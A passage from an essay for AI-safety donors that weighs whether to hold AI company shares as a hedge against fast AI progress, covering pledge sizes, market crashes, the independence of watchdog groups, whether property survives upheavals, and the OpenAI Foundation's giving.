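| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | 5–20% | $6–22 billion |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $66 billion | 5–30% | $3–20 billion |
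| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | 0–10% | $0–7 billion |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's stake | $3–12 billion | 25–75% | $1–9 billion |
| Total | | | $10–58 billion |

The total would be $24 billion larger if staff also gave AI safety 10% of the $240 billion they have not pledged. It could also be smaller, since the founders have other interests. Pollard reports that the Treasury Secretary said at least one founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

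These figures give a rough idea of how hedged the field is. If Moskovitz and Tuna eventually give AI safety another $7 billion from the rest of their fortune, and this money behaves like an index fund, AI shares make up about 60% of the field's money in the low case and 90% in the high case. With the returns in the example, the field is about three to five times richer in the fast world, so a small donor gains by hedging only if need is at least three to five times as great there.

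In the threshold model, research was worth 3.35 times as much in the fast world as in the slow one if the problem was easier, and much less if it was harder. Even the favourable case is therefore close to break-even once we count other donors' AI wealth. A small donor who is unsure how hard the problem is has a fairly good reason not to hedge.

### If AI shares crash

Effective altruists were already debating in 2024 how a crash in AI shares would affect safety groups. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had lost more than half its market value in 2018 and again in 2022. Its option prices in 2024 implied a volatility of 60% a year, and a share that volatile has roughly a 15% chance of halving within a year.

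AI shares could fall even if AI progress doesn't stall. Customers might adopt AI more slowly than investors hoped, interest rates might rise, or a recession might pull down shares of every kind. Donors who also owned cryptocurrency or other shares would probably lose money on those at the same time.

If AI shares crashed, safety groups would lose funding and cut projects, and some staff would leave. People who had warned about AI might look like alarmists who fell for a bubble, and legislators might lose interest in the subject for years. A crash could also slow AI down a little by making it harder for developers to raise money. That would give safety researchers more time, which would partly make up for the lost funding.

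Lewars argues that a philanthropic dollar will be worth the most just after a crash, when most donors have lost money and only those who diversified still have some to give. The commenter on Chen's questions thought funding would be worth much less then. The commenter could be right if AI shares fall because the technology has disappointed, since safety work would have less danger to reduce. Lewars could be right if they fall while AI keeps advancing, because the danger would remain and most donors would have less to give.

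The next table includes both kinds of crash. It assumes that all other safety money is in AI shares, which triple in a boom and halve in a crash, and that need is four times as great when progress is fast.

| | Probability | Field's funds | Need | Value of an extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, AI shares boom | 40% | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Fast progress, AI shares crash | 20% | 1 | 4 | 4.00 |
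| Slow progress, AI shares crash | 40% | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

AI shares return 1.5 times the investment on average here. An asset that returns 1.5 times in every case does about 57% more good, and over half of that good comes from the middle row. A model with only a fast world and a slow one leaves out the middle case, which makes AI shares look better than they are.

### The market in late 2026

Between October 6 and November 20, Nvidia's shares fell by 47.5%, the Nasdaq index by 17.9% and the S&P 500 by 11.6% (Bomey 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). METR reported in November that AI progress had sped up. A donor who bought Nvidia shares in early October as a hedge against fast progress would have lost almost half the money even though AI was advancing quickly.

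Most safety donors did not suffer a loss like that, because their AI wealth is mainly in Anthropic. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion earlier in the year, and it listed at about $1.5 trillion during the sell-off. Its shares closed at around $97 on the first day and had fallen to $85 by the next afternoon. On November 25, they rose while chip and data-centre shares kept falling (Deutscher, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*, 2026). By December 4, they were at $91.88, after an 11% gain in a single day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026).

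Two months of prices give some reason not to treat "AI shares" as one asset, though they can't establish how these shares will behave over a decade. The field's AI holdings are mostly in one developer, so a small donor who still wants to gain from fast progress would overlap less with others by buying shares in chip makers or rival developers.

Which company donors hold shares in could also matter for safety. If a less careful rival overtook Anthropic, safety donors with Anthropic shares would become poorer just when outside work might be needed more. But if Anthropic stayed ahead, safety groups might get access to the best models more easily, which would help them turn money into research. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

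### Whose money counts

Safety donors don't pool their money, although the marginal-funder argument treats them as if they did. What matters to a donor is how much money is available for the particular work they want to fund. A donor who wants more of the technical research that Anthropic already likes can probably count on much of the founders' $112 billion, but one campaigning to halt AI development can't.

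The pledges may also come to less than their paper value, since the founders can withdraw theirs. Suppose the field has ten times as much money in the fast world as in the slow one if the pledges are kept, but only twice as much if they are broken, and there is a 30% chance that they are broken. Before allowing for need, a dollar in the fast world is then worth, on average, 0.7 × 1/10 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.22 times as much as in the slow world. For a dollar to be worth the same in both, need would have to be about 4.5 times as great in the fast world, rather than 10 times. The chance of broken pledges has this large an effect because a dollar does five times as much good when they are broken.

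Delays have a similar effect. If everyone can use only half their money in the fast world, the field has less to spend, so each usable dollar does twice as much good and the break-even need stays at 10. But a small donor with listed shares can sell much faster than a founder. In the earlier two-year example, the small donor could use 75% of their money in the fast world and 95% in the slow one, while a founder could use 25% and 85%. If founders hold all the other money, the small donor's break-even need falls from 10 to about 3.7. This advantage mostly disappears once the founders' lock-up ends.

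### Money that watchdogs can accept

Some groups won't take AI money, however much is available. METR does not accept donations from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. In practice it has been stricter. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses gifts from frontier developers and their employees. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does accept money from large AI companies. In March, the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI had no published policy on gifts from these companies' employees.

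Anthropic's safety policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision, has pointed out that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofit that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that depends on those donations would find it harder to criticise the company and to persuade the public that it had been fair.

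Groups that oppose the companies outright may instead struggle to raise money from donors who hold AI shares. Transformer expects little Anthropic money to reach PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that donors who share a workplace, friends, advisers and a financial interest in Anthropic will tend to fund similar things, even if none of them intends to protect the company. The essay acknowledges that drug company employees do donate to their industry's critics, and it names other sources of money, including government safety institutes and older foundations such as Hewlett and MacArthur.

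Independent money is therefore scarce in its own right, and it may stay scarce in a boom. Suppose a watchdog can draw on $50 million of independent money if AI progress is slow and $60 million if it is fast. For a donor to that group, the break-even need is 60/50, or 1.2, rather than three to five. If the group's work matters twice as much when progress is fast, the donor should hedge, however rich Anthropic's staff become.

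Such a donor should be careful about which shares to buy. A large stake in an AI developer might compromise a gift to a group that evaluates that developer, while shares in a chip maker would not obviously do so. Any donor who expects to give away an AI fortune also has a reason to hope AI companies do well, which could affect how the donor judges a proposal to slow AI down.

### A small donor

A small donor can turn all this into a yearly return that AI shares must earn. The good an extra dollar does rises with need and falls as the field gets richer, so the adjustment to an asset's expected return is approximately

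volatility of the asset × (correlation with need × volatility of need − correlation with the field's funds × volatility of the field's funds)

Suppose need has a volatility of 20% and the field's funds 30%. Suppose also that AI shares have a volatility of 30% and correlations of 0.3 with need and 0.9 with the field's funds. The adjustment for AI shares is then 30% × (6% − 27%), or −6.3 points a year. For an index fund with a volatility of 15% and correlations of 0.15 and 0.7, it is −2.7 points. AI shares therefore have to beat the index fund by about 3.6 points a year to be the better choice.

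A donor with no special view of AI shares should hold fewer than the market does, starting with Anthropic's. Someone who agrees with MacAskill and Davidson that investors badly underestimate AI would still buy AI shares. Commodities are one alternative. Dickens cites a long-run correlation of only 0.23 between commodities and shares, though a recession can bring both down. Commodities, electricity producers and land might also do well if AI transforms the economy, so a donor can buy them without betting against fast progress.

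Small donors are unlikely to overdo this, because it would take billions of dollars to noticeably change the mix of assets behind AI safety. A simpler option for them is to give now. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, reasoned that his dollars are worth more now if a lot of money is about to reach the charities he supports. In the logarithmic model, if the field's funds are about to grow fivefold and need stays the same, a dollar given today does five times as much good as one given afterwards.

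### A large holder

An Anthropic founder can't take the field's wealth as given, because each founder's pledge is worth about $16 billion. A holder of that size should move the whole field towards the best mix, which still includes some AI shares if need is greater in the fast world. With the returns in the $1 million example, the best mix makes the field's wealth in each world proportional to the need there. If need is twice as great in the fast world, a third of the field's money should be in AI shares, and if it is three times as great, about 63% should be. Both figures are below the upper end of the estimated range for current holdings, and the first is also well below the lower end.

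The case for selling some Anthropic shares holds even if that ratio is wrong. A founder could swap them for a basket of AI companies and keep the hedge against fast progress without betting on a single firm. Lewars cites the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder, who studied about 26,000 American shares since 1926 and found that most earned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt. About 4% of the companies accounted for the whole market's net gain. Anthropic may well belong to that 4%, but safety donors lose little by owning less of it if they can get similar returns elsewhere.

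Many holders can't sell their shares yet, but donors who can sell could diversify on their behalf. Moskovitz and Tuna are best placed to do this because much of their fortune is outside Anthropic. They would need to know roughly what the other holders own and intend to give. Even the name of the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's own stake is secret.

### A charity's reserves

A safety charity has more reason than its donors to avoid AI shares. Its income already depends on the value of those shares, and it needs its reserves most when that income falls.

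Suppose a group spends $5 million a year and gets 60% of that money from people with AI wealth. If their giving halves for two years, the group loses $3 million in total. A reserve of that size, about seven months of spending, would cover the gap if the group held it in cash or short-term government bonds. If the reserve were in AI shares that also halved, it would run out after one year.

In theory, donors could offset a charity's investments in their own portfolios, so the charity's choice of assets would make no difference. Muermann and Smetters (2019) show that this happens if donors give purely for their own satisfaction and would just as happily spend the money on something else. Safety donors who care about results, and who often can't sell their shares, are far from meeting these conditions.

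Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to do good effectively, notes that stable funding matters most to small organisations with few funders. They can't grow quickly enough to make full use of a windfall, but a sudden loss can close them. If an organisation has many independent funders, a few will probably do well whatever happens. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. A safety group whose ten donors all hold Anthropic shares may be closer to having one funder than ten, because the donors' wealth depends on the same company.

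## Property in upheavals: will AI shares buy anything after the transition?

Some donors would keep AI shares even if every good safety project already had enough money, because they want to own part of a much richer world after the transition and use it well. Their shares don't have to pay out in time to prevent a catastrophe, but will be useful only if other people prevent it. These donors hope to improve the future and leave Forethought's other task, preventing AI takeover, to someone else.

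### Why ownership might matter more

The economic argument comes from *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When the rich accumulate capital, each extra unit earns less, because a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Wages rise because workers have better equipment. This has helped keep the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners rather than workers, between 20% and 40% in rich countries.

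If AI and robots can do all the work, owners can keep adding machines without adding workers. The return on machines then doesn't collapse as their number grows, and capital's share of income rises towards 100%. Someone who has no job and owns a millionth of the world's capital gets 0.3 millionths of world income when that share is 30%, and a full millionth when it is 100%. Someone who lives on wages could end up depending on the state.

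Trammell and Patel expect that nearly everything will eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most and take enough risk to grow quickly without going bust. Foundations that spend slowly would own a growing share. American law generally requires foundations to spend 5% of their assets each year, but that hardly matters if the assets earn 30%.

Trammell and Patel note that share prices might fall even while dividends rise. In that case, a hedger who has to sell shares to pay for research would lose, while an owner could collect the dividends.

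L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* is more about power than income. Money is surprisingly bad at buying talent today, because the best people are hard to identify and often care about things other than pay. Once an AI can do their work, anyone who can afford the chips can run copies of it. Governments and companies also lose much of their reason to look after people whose labour they no longer need.

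Many readers took this as advice to save. Rudolf said in the comments that the essay was about power shifting away from people in general, not about whether individuals should save.

### The aristocrats' mistake

The blogger Beren doubts that owners will keep their position. Beren's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* points out that landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, but lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, in many countries without violence. Factories and railways offered far higher returns than farmland, and the people who built them often started with little money and reinvested their profits.

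The aristocrats would have struggled to buy a piece of everything, because most of the growth came from new firms. Beren argues that even today nobody can buy a fund that holds every promising start-up. Trammell and Patel see the same problem. By their figures, private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They also note that most of the profit from a new technology usually goes to the owners of whatever it makes more useful. Railways, for example, enriched the people who shipped goods more than the people who laid track. Shares in AI developers could therefore disappoint even if AI succeeds.

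Beren's readers disagreed about whether fortunes survive upheavals. One said that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another cited the French royals and the Qing dynasty as counterexamples, and said that people notice only the families who survived. Even the survivors are a discouraging example for a donor who wants to shape the future. That donor's influence depends on their share of wealth, and a family can stay comfortable for two centuries while its share of the country's wealth falls by 99%.

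A third reader thought the analogy would fail if the alignment problem were solved. An aristocrat couldn't make factory owners and workers devote themselves to enriching him, but the owner of a reliably obedient AI could make it work to enrich its owner, so existing owners would probably keep most of the capital. If this is right, the value of the donor's shares depends on the success of the safety work that the donor chose not to fund.

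### How the ways of failing multiply

The donor's claim has to survive several dangers in turn. Each percentage in the table is conditional on the shares having survived the dangers in the rows above it. The 76% is Mia Taylor's estimate for the 2027 scenario, and the other figures are invented.

| | Chance of surviving, or fraction kept | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| No AI takeover | 80% | 80% |
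| No seizure of power by a few people | 76% | 61% |
| No nationalisation without fair payment | 85% | 52% |
| The company still matters | 50% | 26% |
| Kept after heavy taxes | 60% | 16% |
| Kept after dilution | 50% | 8% |

Dilution happens when a company issues new shares to raise money or pay staff, which makes each existing share a smaller part of the company. An AI company that needs vast sums for data centres may issue many new shares.

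A donor who owns shares in many AI companies can ignore the fourth row, because the winners' gains should make up for the losers' losses. Ignoring that row raises the final figure from 8% to 16%. The other dangers could hit every AI company at once, so owning shares in more companies doesn't help.

A good government may also tax away much of what a donor's AI shares earn. Trammell and Patel think redistribution gets easier as long as democracy lasts, because the state no longer has to let people keep their earnings to get them to work. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, June 2026) categorizes the main proposals for sharing the gains. If democracy collapses, the new rulers have little reason to respect outside shareholders' claims. The donor keeps the most under a government that protects property but can't or won't tax it much.

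That case is more plausible than it sounds, because capital can move. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If the investor puts all new money into the other country and capital earns 100% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country within a year. At a return of 5%, this would take more than eight years. To prevent this, governments would have to agree on a common tax, which they have rarely managed.

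Taxes are also less of a loss to an altruist than to other owners, because a government may spend the money on something the altruist would have supported.

Shareholders could lose their money without any dramatic event. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical in which some nobles make the laws so complicated that the others lose their property through due process. A small shareholder facing AI lawyers could be in a similar position.

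### What happened to owners before

Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices from 39 countries. Between 1921 and 1996, American shares rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, the most of any country, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. Leaving out dividends, $1 grew to about $23.50 in the United States and $1.80 in the median country, so an investor in 1921 would have had to know which country to choose to earn the American return.

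Some markets disappeared. According to NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), which summarises an earlier version of the study, markets that closed for good had fallen by 27% in the year before they closed, compared with 16% for those that later recovered. Nvidia's shares fell by more than 27% this autumn, so a donor can't count on prices to show when to sell.

Spreading money across countries helped a great deal. A world index that counts each market only since its last interruption rose by 5.35% a year. One that includes the failed markets, assuming they lost half their value, rose by 4.74%. The difference compounds to about 55% over 75 years, which is serious but far from a total loss.

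An assumed loss of 50% is probably too small. The published version of the study assumed 75%, and Białkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, argue for 100%. Shareholders in Russia after 1917 and China after 1949 lost all their rights, and the reopening of stock exchanges decades later did not help them. Białkowski and Ronn also count Germany from 1933, Austria from 1938 and France from 1940 as total losses because, although some owners kept their shares, the regime could decide at any time who counted as an owner. These cases are a reason to doubt that property law would survive a seizure of power simply because the new rulers would find it convenient.

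Ownership survived some grave threats. Britain and Sweden both faced possible invasion in the Second World War, but they kept their constitutions and their markets recovered. In China, the Nationalist government banned share trading in August 1948, before the Communists took Shanghai. Some companies listed in Shanghai moved their shares to Hong Kong, where trading continued, according to Global Financial Data's *The Fall of the Shanghai Stock Exchange*.

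Other owners kept their shares but couldn't sell them. Nearly every stock exchange in the world had closed by the start of August 1914, and Berlin's stayed shut until 1917, as Global Financial Data's *World War 1 and Global Stock Markets* describes. A three-year closure would ruin a plan to sell shares to fund urgent research, but someone who wanted to own part of the post-war economy could wait.

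The biggest difference with AI is that a takeover would destroy every market, while diversification worked in past revolutions and invasions because some markets survived. Even a purely political upheaval would be hard to diversify against if it happened in the United States, where the leading developers are. AI could also change which assets matter within a few years, whereas landowning families had generations to move into industry.

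The American record is more encouraging for owners, because the country's courts and markets have survived two world wars and a depression. Rudolf also cites *The Great Leveler*, which finds that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never from deliberate policy. If that pattern holds, the 60% in the tax row is too pessimistic, though war and revolution would still threaten the rows above it. History offers little evidence about the first row, because no previous upheaval involved machines that could run companies, or take them, without human help.

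### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation already owns the kind of stake these arguments recommend. At the end of 2025, it had about $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It also kept control of OpenAI after the company's October 2025 restructuring, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

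The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it owned at the end of the year. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation began the year with only about $14 million and had held its new stake for two months. Almost all the money went to 208 community groups, which received $40.5 million in grants that December, according to the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

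The Foundation's giving has sped up a lot since. In March, board chair Bret Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* promised at least $1 billion over the following year. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the tax filing, says the Foundation approved $1 billion of grants in the past eight months and has paid out several hundred million. That is about 24 times as much as it gave in 2025, but only 0.6% of its assets.

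The Foundation has also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. WDBO, an American radio station, reported that this commitment came without a time frame. At the recent pace of approvals, approving the full amount would take almost 17 years. The Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so it is not bound by the 5% rule, which would require it to spend more than $8 billion a year.

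The OpenAI Foundation has some of the same problems as other holders of AI wealth. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out that much of the foundation's wealth exists only on paper. The foundation is also short of staff. In August, it said its team was still small and advertised more than 20 jobs, including one to build the systems for making grants on this scale.

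A donor worried about AI takeover cannot assume that the Foundation will spend this money on preventing it. The Foundation's plans include Alzheimer's disease, health data, jobs and community programmes. Model safety is one of three initial areas in its AI resilience programme, alongside biosecurity and the effects of AI on children. Critics also question the Foundation's independence from OpenAI. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition that monitors OpenAI, asked whether it was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". If the Foundation is independent, its control of OpenAI could matter more than anything it buys with the shares, but a small shareholder has no such control.

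### Would one more altruistic owner matter?

The OpenAI Foundation's stake, the Anthropic founders' pledges, Anthropic staff pledges with the company's match, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund total about $415 billion. A donor with $1 million would add 0.00024% to that. Whether the addition matters depends on how the donor wants to use the money.

Some goals, such as ending poverty, take only a limited amount of money. Rudolf calculates that once American billionaires' wealth had doubled 16 times, giving 1% of it to people abroad would be enough to provide everyone on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000. That would take enormous economic growth, but if it happened, a few generous owners could end poverty, and one more owner's giving would not help further with that goal.

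Other goals have no obvious point at which more resources stop helping. A commenter on Rudolf's essay asked what anyone could do with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half of one. Another replied that twice the resources might let someone live twice as long. An altruist who wants as many good lives as possible has an even stronger reason to want the whole planet, because twice the resources could support about twice as many lives. For this donor, the money keeps its value however much other altruists own, unless they already own everything.

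Other goals depend on rules, such as what rights AI systems should have. A tiny shareholder probably has no influence over those rules, while a large one might decide them, so the value of shares for these goals doesn't grow in proportion to their price.

The donor's aims also have to differ from those of whoever would otherwise own the resources. One reader of Rudolf's essay doubted that the rich would stay generous to distant strangers through the cultural changes that superintelligence could cause. In their estimates for 2027, MacAskill gave a 16% chance that people with good enough values would end up in power, while Taylor gave 57%. An altruistic owner adds much more if MacAskill's estimate is right.

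### Safety now or a share later

The same commenters tried to work out what a donor's savings would amount to. One put the world's wealth at $500 trillion, which makes $1 million two billionths of it. Suppose AI shares raise the donor's share tenfold, before the losses in the earlier table. The donor can then compare

value of owning = share of the world's resources × fraction kept × (1 − K)

value of a safety grant = reduction in takeover risk × K

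As before, K is how good a future without a takeover would be. The first line rests on the generous assumption that the donor uses every resource perfectly, while everyone else achieves only K.

With 16% kept and MacAskill's K of 0.044 for 2027, owning $1 million of AI shares is worth about three billionths of the best achievable future. A $1 million safety grant does more good than that if it lowers the chance of a takeover by more than one in 15 million, or one in 86 million with Taylor's K of 0.21. Under MacAskill's numbers, which are more favourable to owning, $1 billion of safety funding would have to reduce the risk by 0.007 percentage points to do as much good as owning the shares.

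Most funders of safety work think it does far better than that. In Cook and Corlouer's model, at the larger budgets, $1 million raises the chance of success by about one in 120,000, more than 120 times the increase the grant needs. Their inputs were guesses, but would have to be wrong by a factor of over 100 to change the answer. Even if AI stock raised the donor's share a hundredfold, the grant would still do about 12 times as much good.

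Owning could still be better for someone who thinks takeover is very unlikely, or that more money can't reduce the risk. It also looks better for an extremely patient owner. Suppose capital earns 50% a year, most owners reinvest 80% of their income, and the altruist reinvests 95%. The altruist's share of the world then grows by about 5% a year, and would take roughly 90 years to grow 120-fold and match the grant. With a 1% chance each year of losing everything, the altruist has a 40% chance of still owning it then.

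Other people may also refuse to let the most frugal owners end up with everything. Trammell and Patel suggest this could be prevented by making rich individuals spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as foundations already must.
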